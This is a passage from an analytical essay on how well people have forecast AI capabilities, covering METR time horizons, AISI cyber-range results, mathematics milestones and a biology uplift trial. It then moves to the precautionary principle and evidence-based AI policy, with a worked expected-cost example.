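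Capabilities are hard to forecast partly because benchmark scores are noisy. Kearns notes that models may have seen the questions in training, the answer key may contain mistakes, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a score considerably. Earlier researchers had estimated a few underlying capabilities from many benchmarks and used those to predict new scores, but Kearns argues that their estimates mostly reflected model size. In the thesis, Kearns proposes a statistical model in which capabilities depend on size and scores depend on capabilities, with some error in the scores. Fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately than the older method. This is progress on a slightly different problem from forecasting the capabilities of future models, because the tests were new but the AI models already existed.

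Developers are best placed to forecast from small models, since only they have them, but they seldom publish predictions that outsiders could check later. The EU's code of practice does not change this, because signatories need not publish their forecasts in full.

### Trends across released models

Outsiders can plot released models by date instead. The most widely used trend of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates the difficulty of each by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the length of the task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has the form

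chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time.

A model with a two-hour horizon cannot do every task that takes a person two hours. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of one and a half to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives its horizon for 80% success as 25 minutes. If the curve relating task length to success held at higher reliability, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them, so the half-minute figure is only a rough illustration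 of how much shorter tasks must be for the model to do them reliably.

METR first published the trend in March 2025, when it found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, METR also noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be three to five months, though only six models supported this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. From that starting point, the seven-month trend implied a horizon of 2.4 hours by November, and the faster trend implied between 3.5 and 8 hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that month, and METR estimated its horizon at 5.3 hours, with an interval of 2.8 to 12.2. The faster trend had given the better forecast.

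That 5.3 hours comes from a revised set of tasks, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The revision shows how much a trend can depend on the tasks used to measure it. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models it had measured before. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

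The revised figures, published in January 2026, give three forecasts for the following November, a year after Opus 4.5:

| Period METR fitted | Doubling time | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

METR published new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, so the middle row was very close. The match is partly luck, because METR had changed its tasks again, and nobody could have known in January which row to choose when the rows differ by a factor of almost five.

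On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December. If the November figure is about right, the January forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7, or less than three months of progress, and the revised guess was too high by a larger factor. However, the revised guess was about the kind of software tasks in METR's old test, and the new test includes more open-ended tasks.

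The episode is a good reason not to revise a forecast too far on one result. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had completed most of the longest tasks at least once, leaving little to measure it with. At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval covers almost 16 months of progress. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had published no horizon for several leading models. It mentioned the problem in the title of its November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

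Forecasts that extend trends are sometimes too high. "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, predicted that models would solve 85% of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the middle of that year. The best score at publication was about 64%. By August it had risen to about 75%, according to a comment in the LessWrong thread, which was roughly half the expected gain. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth in horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer rapidly increase the share of compute they used for reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful answers. It is too early to say whether that forecast was right, because METR's latest doubling time is longer than its estimate for the period since 2024 but shorter than its estimate for the period since 2023.

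### Asking people

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks over the following four years. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and around 50% by 2025. A Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022, reaching the forecast for 2025 three years early. On MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%.

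The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger test. In 2022, it asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on other subjects, about risks to humanity and about AI progress. By 2025 some of the questions had come due:

| What had happened by mid-2025 | Probability from AI specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
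| The best score on MATH | 21% | 9% |
| The best score on MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more, despite their better general record. Superforecasters often start from how slowly things usually change, which works for most political and economic questions but seems to have misled them here. The three results are not independent, because anyone who wrongly expected slower AI progress would have got all three wrong. The table is therefore weaker evidence about human forecasting than it looks.

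The institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if orders for synthetic DNA were also checked and the models had stronger protections. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and its partners found that a model released in April 2025 had already done so.

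That forecast about a test score was therefore wrong by at least five years. The forecast of harm is much harder to check. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 86% if the yearly chance is 1.5%, and 97% if it is 0.3%, so a decade without one would hardly help anyone decide which figure was right. Probabilities like these can still guide decisions, and the drop from 1.5% to 0.4% shows how much experts think safeguards can reduce the risk. But nobody can claim a track record in forecasting such disasters, and a good record of forecasting benchmark scores does not make up for that.

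Bengio and colleagues drew on research by the institute and the OECD for the forecasts in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. According to the report, progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. This range may help officials make contingency plans, but as a forecast it is almost impossible to prove wrong, because it covers nearly everything that could happen and the report's summary gives no probabilities for the three paths.

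### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, but this is not quite evidence of a failed forecast. The analysts assembled the index and drew the trend line in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced the model, so nobody had published a prediction for it on that scale. The same analysis put OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released around the same time, about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of one to five months.

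The closest thing to an earlier forecast is AISI's trend in the length of hacking tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate gives nearly a threefold increase and the second nearly a sixfold one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

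It is hard to say how far the two models exceeded the trend. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability under a fixed limit on the amount of text it could process. If that length doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach about 40 minutes by the following April. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line, and six tasks are too few to establish what length of task Mythos Preview can reliably complete, but the gap is far too wide for these problems to explain fully. AISI had cautioned that its fitted curve was "not a future prediction", and could not tell whether the two models were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend.

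Whether Mythos Preview broke a trend also depends on which models the trend includes. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, reports an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who placed the model on Epoch AI's general index. Naam found that it was well above Anthropic's earlier progress but not above the industry's, because Anthropic had moved from behind OpenAI to slightly ahead. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the comparison was meaningful. A government worried about what the most capable model anywhere can do needs the industry's trend, while Anthropic needs its own to plan its safeguards. Neither would replace a trend for hacking alone, where Epoch AI found the gain.

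Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. Epoch AI found that some of those tests had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. It also found that both models were near the maximum score on others. Newer and harder tests of exploiting flaws showed a clear gap between the two models. A forecaster who compared them in April, using the tests then available, could reasonably have concluded that nothing unusual had happened.

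Nobody could extrapolate a trend for finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, because no public test was hard enough to separate the best models. The remaining evidence conflicts. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, and Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But the security startup AISLE found that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the advantage of Mythos Preview was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

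That may still be a large practical gain, since people have to check each report, but it would hardly show up in a count of flaws per model. It is also close to people's original worry. As Wiblin pointed out, they were most concerned about models finding serious new flaws in important software, and there are no good benchmarks for that.

### The Zero Energy range

AISI had an expectation about its next test but never published a number for it. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building and securing a much harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The new range followed many of the practices defenders recommend, and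 its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). He gave no date, so the size of AISI's error can't be calculated, but its staff spent five months on the test and presumably did not expect it to fail to separate the leading models on first use.

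The mistake is easy to understand in hindsight. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a range that takes five months to build and must stay too hard for models for another year has to be about twelve times as demanding as what they can do when design begins. Few people would deliberately build a test that far out of reach, and the required difficulty rises further as the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

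On this range, the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks like the sharpest kind of capability jump, from complete failure to complete success in one generation. Some of that sharpness comes from the scoring, which counts only breaking into the whole network as a success, so Sol may have got most of the way and still failed. The number of runs was also small. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty.

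GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have a perfect score, so time and cost give a better picture of the improvement. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168. If AISI had measured how far Sol got per dollar, it might have been able to estimate when a later model would finish. Constantin also reports that models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. A forecast based on how well earlier models used existing tools could easily have missed this.

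AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a real attack would succeed against an alert company. They are consistent with OpenAI's own rating of both models at its "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI had reason to expect trouble, since GPT-6 Astra had already scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the harder tests of exploiting flaws, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Forecasters can't tell from a perfect score how far the model's ability exceeds what the test can measure.

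### Mathematics

Forecasters have been too cautious about AI progress in mathematics for five years, despite repeated warnings. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants thought AI was very unlikely to win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

By early 2022, Paul Christiano, who expected AI to improve fairly gradually, had given an 8% chance that AI would earn gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress, had given at least 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's estimate, but only by a factor of two. The result does little to settle whether progress is smooth, because both had thought it unlikely.

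At the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts. The median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Each of the seven problems carries a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. Within a year, AI had played a central part in solving two more. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, Live Science reported. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. An early success is consistent with a 60% chance by 2040, but anyone who had used the panel's median to decide when to prepare would have been more than a decade late.

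Benchmarks gave more warning than the panel did. Models' scores had been rising steadily for some time on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with answers a program can check, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on its hardest tier. But this progress on set problems didn't show when AI would prove an open conjecture. As with hacking, the trend was visible, but nobody knew which point on it corresponded to the result that mattered.

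These mathematics results changed some people's forecasts of other AI capabilities. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described one such change in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Neither date has arrived, so the change shows only that the mathematics results surprised an attentive observer. In a debate Patel hosted that month, the researcher Ege Erdil still gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

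Patel's inference depends on whether success in mathematics carries over to other fields. Mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check a formal proof, while much other work has no such check. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. METR found a wider gap in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Choosing a good research question is more like designing such a test than proving a theorem, which is a reason for some caution about forecasts based on mathematics alone.

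### From scores to practical help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a gap between test scores and practical help. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over several weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

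AI made no significant difference to the main result, the number of people who completed the core tasks. About four people (5.2%) did so in the group with AI, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group without. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though chance could plausibly explain the difference. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

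A range that wide includes both a slight hindrance and a more than twofold gain, so the trial does not show that the models were useless. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so it could have detected only a very large effect on the main result. It does rule out that AI in 2025 could reliably turn novices into competent virologists. Someone might have inferred that it could from the test that spring on which a model matched a team of experts. But that test measured written answers to laboratory problems, and a novice also needs steady hands, practice, and the ability to notice that something has gone wrong before asking about it.

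Forecasts about biology were wrong in opposite directions at about the same time. Models reached the test score at least five years earlier than experts expected, but people who took the score as a measure of danger would have expected too much practical help. Developers had to make release decisions without the trial's results. As Bengio and colleagues note, several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That decision was sensible given the evidence they had, and the trial does not make it a mistake. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and later ones may well give more help.

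A similar gap appears in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI describes a trial of six models on Epoch's own tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. Models that fall short of this standard may still be dangerous, because an attacker who can keep trying needs less reliability than an employer does.

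Forecasts about actual attacks are the hardest to assess. In March 2026, Anthropic was privately warning officials that Mythos would make large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A source briefed on the coming models said such an attack could come in 2026. Because "much more likely" is not a specific probability, neither a year without a large attack nor a single attack would show whether the warning was right. Epoch AI notes that critics emphasized GPT-5.5's release, which did not lead to a catastrophe even though the model matched Mythos Preview on many tests.

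The warning also changed the risk it described. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations and committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to fixing software flaws before attackers could exploit them. If those repairs prevented an attack, the forecast would look wrong partly because people acted on it. An assessor can learn from such a case only if the forecast gives the chance of harm both with and without the safeguard, as the experts on biological risk did in 2025, and if there are records of attempted as well as successful attacks.

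## What evidence would justify acting early

A forecast can be wrong quite often and still be worth acting on if acting imposes little burden and the harm would be severe. The strength of evidence needed therefore depends on the policy. Regulators of chemicals, medicines and pollution have argued about this for decades, mostly in terms of the precautionary principle.

### Weak and strong precaution

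The precautionary principle has no single wording. In its weak form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 1998, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued a much stronger version, the Wingspread Declaration. They called for precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if some causal links remain unproven, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

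In AI policy, the EU's code of practice is closer to the weak form, because it treats scientific doubt as a reason to look ahead rather than to stop. The 2023 pause letter was closer to the strong form, because it asked developers to be confident of good effects before building powerful systems.

Hardly anyone objects to the weak form, but it only removes an excuse for delay and doesn't specify which measures a government should take, or when. The strong form is a definite instruction, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that nobody can follow it consistently. Every option, including regulation and doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. Halting AI training might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a medicine or leave software flaws unrepaired. Advocates of a halt cannot prove that it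 would be harmless, just as a developer cannot prove that a new model would be.

Sunstein thinks the strong form of the precautionary principle seems usable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A test score that jumps from 8% to 80% is easy to remember, so his warning applies to arguments based on capability jumps.

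Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong form shifts the burden of proof, so that firms must study the dangers of their products before harm occurs. He argues that it does not demand the elimination of all risk or ignore trade-offs. Drug regulation works roughly like this, and regulators do approve drugs with known side effects, so the burden need not be paralysing. But someone still has to decide how much proof is enough, which means weighing risks against each other. The burden is also harder to meet when a firm cannot predict what its product will do. This problem arose with SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which called for "reasonable assurance" from developers.

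### A narrower rule for catastrophes

Some philosophers keep the strong form but apply it only to possible catastrophes. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, trace this approach to a 2006 paper by Stephen Gardiner, who based a "core" precautionary principle on the work of John Rawls. Gardiner's principle tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Maximin is absurdly cautious in ordinary life, where it would keep people from crossing the road. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet three conditions:

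- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept.

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that Gardiner also considers only "realistic outcomes", so people need not take precautions against every disaster someone can imagine. *There is no core to precaution*, however, argues that no single decision rule can capture the variety of sensible precautions.

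Even so, Gardiner's conditions help separate policies that campaigners often advocate together. If dangerous capabilities arrive without warning, governments have no reliable probabilities and meet the first condition. The second depends on what they would have to give up. Society would lose little if developers had to report test results and protect their models from theft. An indefinite halt could forfeit decades of medical and scientific progress, which many people would care about a great deal. Gardiner's principle therefore supports modest precautions against catastrophe much more clearly than an indefinite pause. Once reliable forecasts exist, the first condition no longer holds, and officials can use the probabilities.

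### A worked example

The usual way to use probabilities is to compare expected costs and benefits. *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005) recommends this comparison as the foundation of a more principled approach. Suppose a government has just begun work on a rule that will take 18 months to put in place, and the median forecast puts a dangerous capability 24 months away. Officials could also adopt a stopgap today, such as temporary limits on new releases, in case the capability arrives before the rule takes effect. The stopgap costs 1 unit whether or not it is needed, and it prevents a loss of 5 units if the capability arrives within 18 months.

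The stopgap is worth its cost if the chance of early arrival is above 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If the error in the forecast follows a normal distribution, that chance is

p = Φ((s − m)/σ)

where s is the time the rule takes, m is the median forecast and σ is the standard deviation of the error, all in months. Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the middle.

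| Median forecast | Standard deviation | Chance of arrival within 18 months | Average loss the stopgap prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 months | 16% | 0.8 |
| 24 months | 12 months | 31% | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 84% | 4.2 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 69% | 3.5 |

With a median of 24 months, only the less certain forecast justifies acting, because the standard deviation has to exceed about seven months. The median falls after the 18-month deadline, so a wider spread makes early arrival more likely. If the median is 12 months, a wider spread makes late arrival more likely and lowers the chance of arrival before the deadline from 84% to 69%. Officials should adopt the stopgap at either probability, but the added uncertainty counts slightly against it. Advocates of precaution often treat uncertainty as a reason to act, and their critics treat it as a reason to wait. Which side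 is right depends on whether the median falls before or after the deadline.

The example assumes that the loss of 5 is an average over cases in which the capability leads to disaster and cases in which it leads to nothing. It also assumes the stopgap works perfectly. If the stopgap prevented only 60% of the loss, the break-even chance would rise to 33%, and even the less certain 24-month forecast would no longer justify using it. Finally, the example gives a certain cost of 1 the same weight as a one-in-five chance of losing 5, although many people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, as they do when they buy insurance.

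The chance of early arrival also depends on the shape of the forecast distribution. A normal curve with a median of 12 months from now and a standard deviation of 12 months gives a 16% chance that some model already has the capability. If thorough tests have ruled that out, the chance of arrival within 18 months falls from 69% to 63%. Real distributions may also be lopsided. If a forecaster stretches only the later half of the range because progress might stall, overall uncertainty grows but early arrival becomes no more likely. Officials should therefore ask for the chance of arrival before their deadline, not just a median and a margin of error.

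A forecast's bias can matter as much as its spread. Forecasters have more often predicted AI capabilities too late than too early, so officials might move the median earlier. Moving it from 24 months to 20 raises the chance in the first row from 16% to 37%, which is enough to justify the stopgap.

A different choice can reverse the effect of uncertainty. Suppose there is no stopgap, and officials must either start the 18-month rule now or start it in six months. Starting now makes the difference if the capability arrives between months 18 and 24. The chance of that is 34% if the standard deviation is 6 months but only 19% if it is 12. If the earlier start costs 1 and being ready in time saves 5, the *more* certain forecast now favours acting. (This ignores the harm that six more months without a rule could do if the capability arrived before month 18.)

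### Waiting to learn

Officials can also wait for better evidence before deciding on the stopgap. Under the 24-month forecast with a standard deviation of 12 months, waiting six months carries a 7% chance that the capability arrives in the meantime, which adds 0.33 to the expected cost. Whether the wait is worth that increase depends on what they learn.

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Adopt the stopgap now | 1.00 |
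| Never adopt it | 1.54 |
| Wait six months, learn nothing, then adopt it | 1.27 |
| Wait six months, learn whether it is necessary, then decide | 0.58 |

The last row assumes perfect knowledge, but waiting would still be better than acting now if a warning sign revealed at least 56% of the remaining early arrivals and gave no false alarms.

The dispute over capability jumps matters most here. If a capability rises sharply and nobody can forecast it, officials learn almost nothing from six months of watching, which puts them in the third row. If it grows smoothly or follows a known pattern, they may be close to the fourth. The same forecast can therefore justify acting in one case and waiting in the other. Officials can learn more while they wait by paying for tests and requiring developers to report results.

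Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early, because nothing learned afterwards can undo it. For example, a developer cannot recall published model weights. But policies can also be hard to reverse. Agencies and companies adapt to a law and may then defend it, and a laboratory that has closed may not reopen. A measure with an expiry date keeps more options open than a permanent one.

### The evidence dilemma

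The *International AI Safety Report* has described the choice between acting early and waiting for more evidence in two ways. The January 2025 edition warned that waiting could make mitigation impossible "if sudden leaps in AI capabilities, and their associated risks, occur". When Bengio and colleagues restated this "evidence dilemma" in 2026, they didn't mention leaps and wrote that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. The newer version is easier to defend because it holds even if every capability improves smoothly.

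California lawmakers used the older version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the sentence about sudden leaps at the start of its July 2025 analysis of SB 53. The committee was responding to critics who thought the evidence too thin to justify regulation, though the bill itself did not depend on sudden leaps.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the expert report that Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047. It took no position on any bill, but it accepted historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, not only observed harm. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

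The nuclear example shows that prediction can be good evidence, but it makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is. Physicists could predict an explosion from a well-tested theory of matter. Researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a larger language model will be able to do, or what people will do with it.

Bommasani and colleagues also warned that waiting may make problems harder to fix. Researchers had described weaknesses in computer networks long before 1988, when a graduate student released a program that spread to 5–10% of the machines on the internet within a day. Governments and engineers mostly responded to individual incidents, and by the time the internet became a commercial network, its insecure foundations were very hard to replace. Their report's other main cases are tobacco and oil companies, which knew about dangers that they publicly played down.

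These cases make a good argument for disclosure, but they are weaker evidence for precaution in general, because in all of them the warnings turned out to be right. A fair test would include false alarms and precautions that did more harm than good. Sunstein discusses possible examples, such as the regulation of genetically modified food, and also cites a collection of cases in which governments acted too slowly.

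Bommasani and colleagues wrote in the California report that AI companies' own reports revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted this in *What They Are Saying* to argue for the transparency duties in SB 53. But the companies had anticipated several of these changes. In February 2025, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, and in May it applied them to Claude Opus 4. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats and that it expected them to reach that level soon. Google said one of its models had passed an early-warning threshold for hacking.

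This is evidence of fast progress with some warning, not of an unpredictable jump. It still supports the transparency duties, perhaps more strongly than an unpredictable jump would, because the companies had forecasts worth sharing. Anthropic's warning came about three months before the model, far less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to use records of similar events, as insurers do, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. The second is to use a physical model, as astronomers can when they estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from a model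 and records of small impacts, but no such model exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

A good record on other questions doesn't show who is right about a rare disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would hugely overstate a one-in-a-million risk, yet their scores would be nearly identical. By Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart with a common scoring rule. That estimate assumes they forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, roughly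 100,000 forecasts might be enough, but nobody will ever score that many forecasts of rare disasters.

In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these estimates. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess does not meet this standard. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

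Much of this is convincing, but it applies to only part of the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because these occur often enough to provide a track record. The arrival date in the worked example is a forecast of that kind, but the loss of 5 is doubtful. Officials can partly avoid estimating the loss by working out how large it would have to be to justify the stopgap. With a 31% chance of early arrival, the stopgap would have to prevent a loss of more than 3.2 times its cost. People who disagree about the exact loss may still agree on whether it exceeds that figure.

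Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but this judgement is about the same unprecedented event and faces the same difficulty. They would presumably reply that people who want to restrict freedom should carry the burden of proof, whereas the Wingspread group put it on people who want to introduce a danger. When evidence is scarce, whoever carries the burden usually loses, so the choice of who carries it can decide the outcome before anyone looks at the evidence.

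Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry more about governments demanding too much proof. They argue that the evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. A lack of past accidents also proves little. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues see a risk that AI companies will do the same. That history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it does not show that the request is always wrong.

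Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025, and the United States only one, a national institute for AI safety.

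Casper and colleagues probably understate the burden of some of these measures. Registering a model is little more than paperwork, but a thorough outside assessment requires scarce experts and can delay a release. Companies may also fear that what they disclose will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

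The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others for its vague agenda, but the position they quote from it, that "highly committal" policy needs strong evidence, is compatible with their own view of substantive rules. Bommasani was later a lead writer of the California report, which recommends outside assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all helped to write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan advised on it. The two camps mainly disagree about how much evidence should be enough for a policy that stops someone from building or releasing a model.

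### If-then commitments

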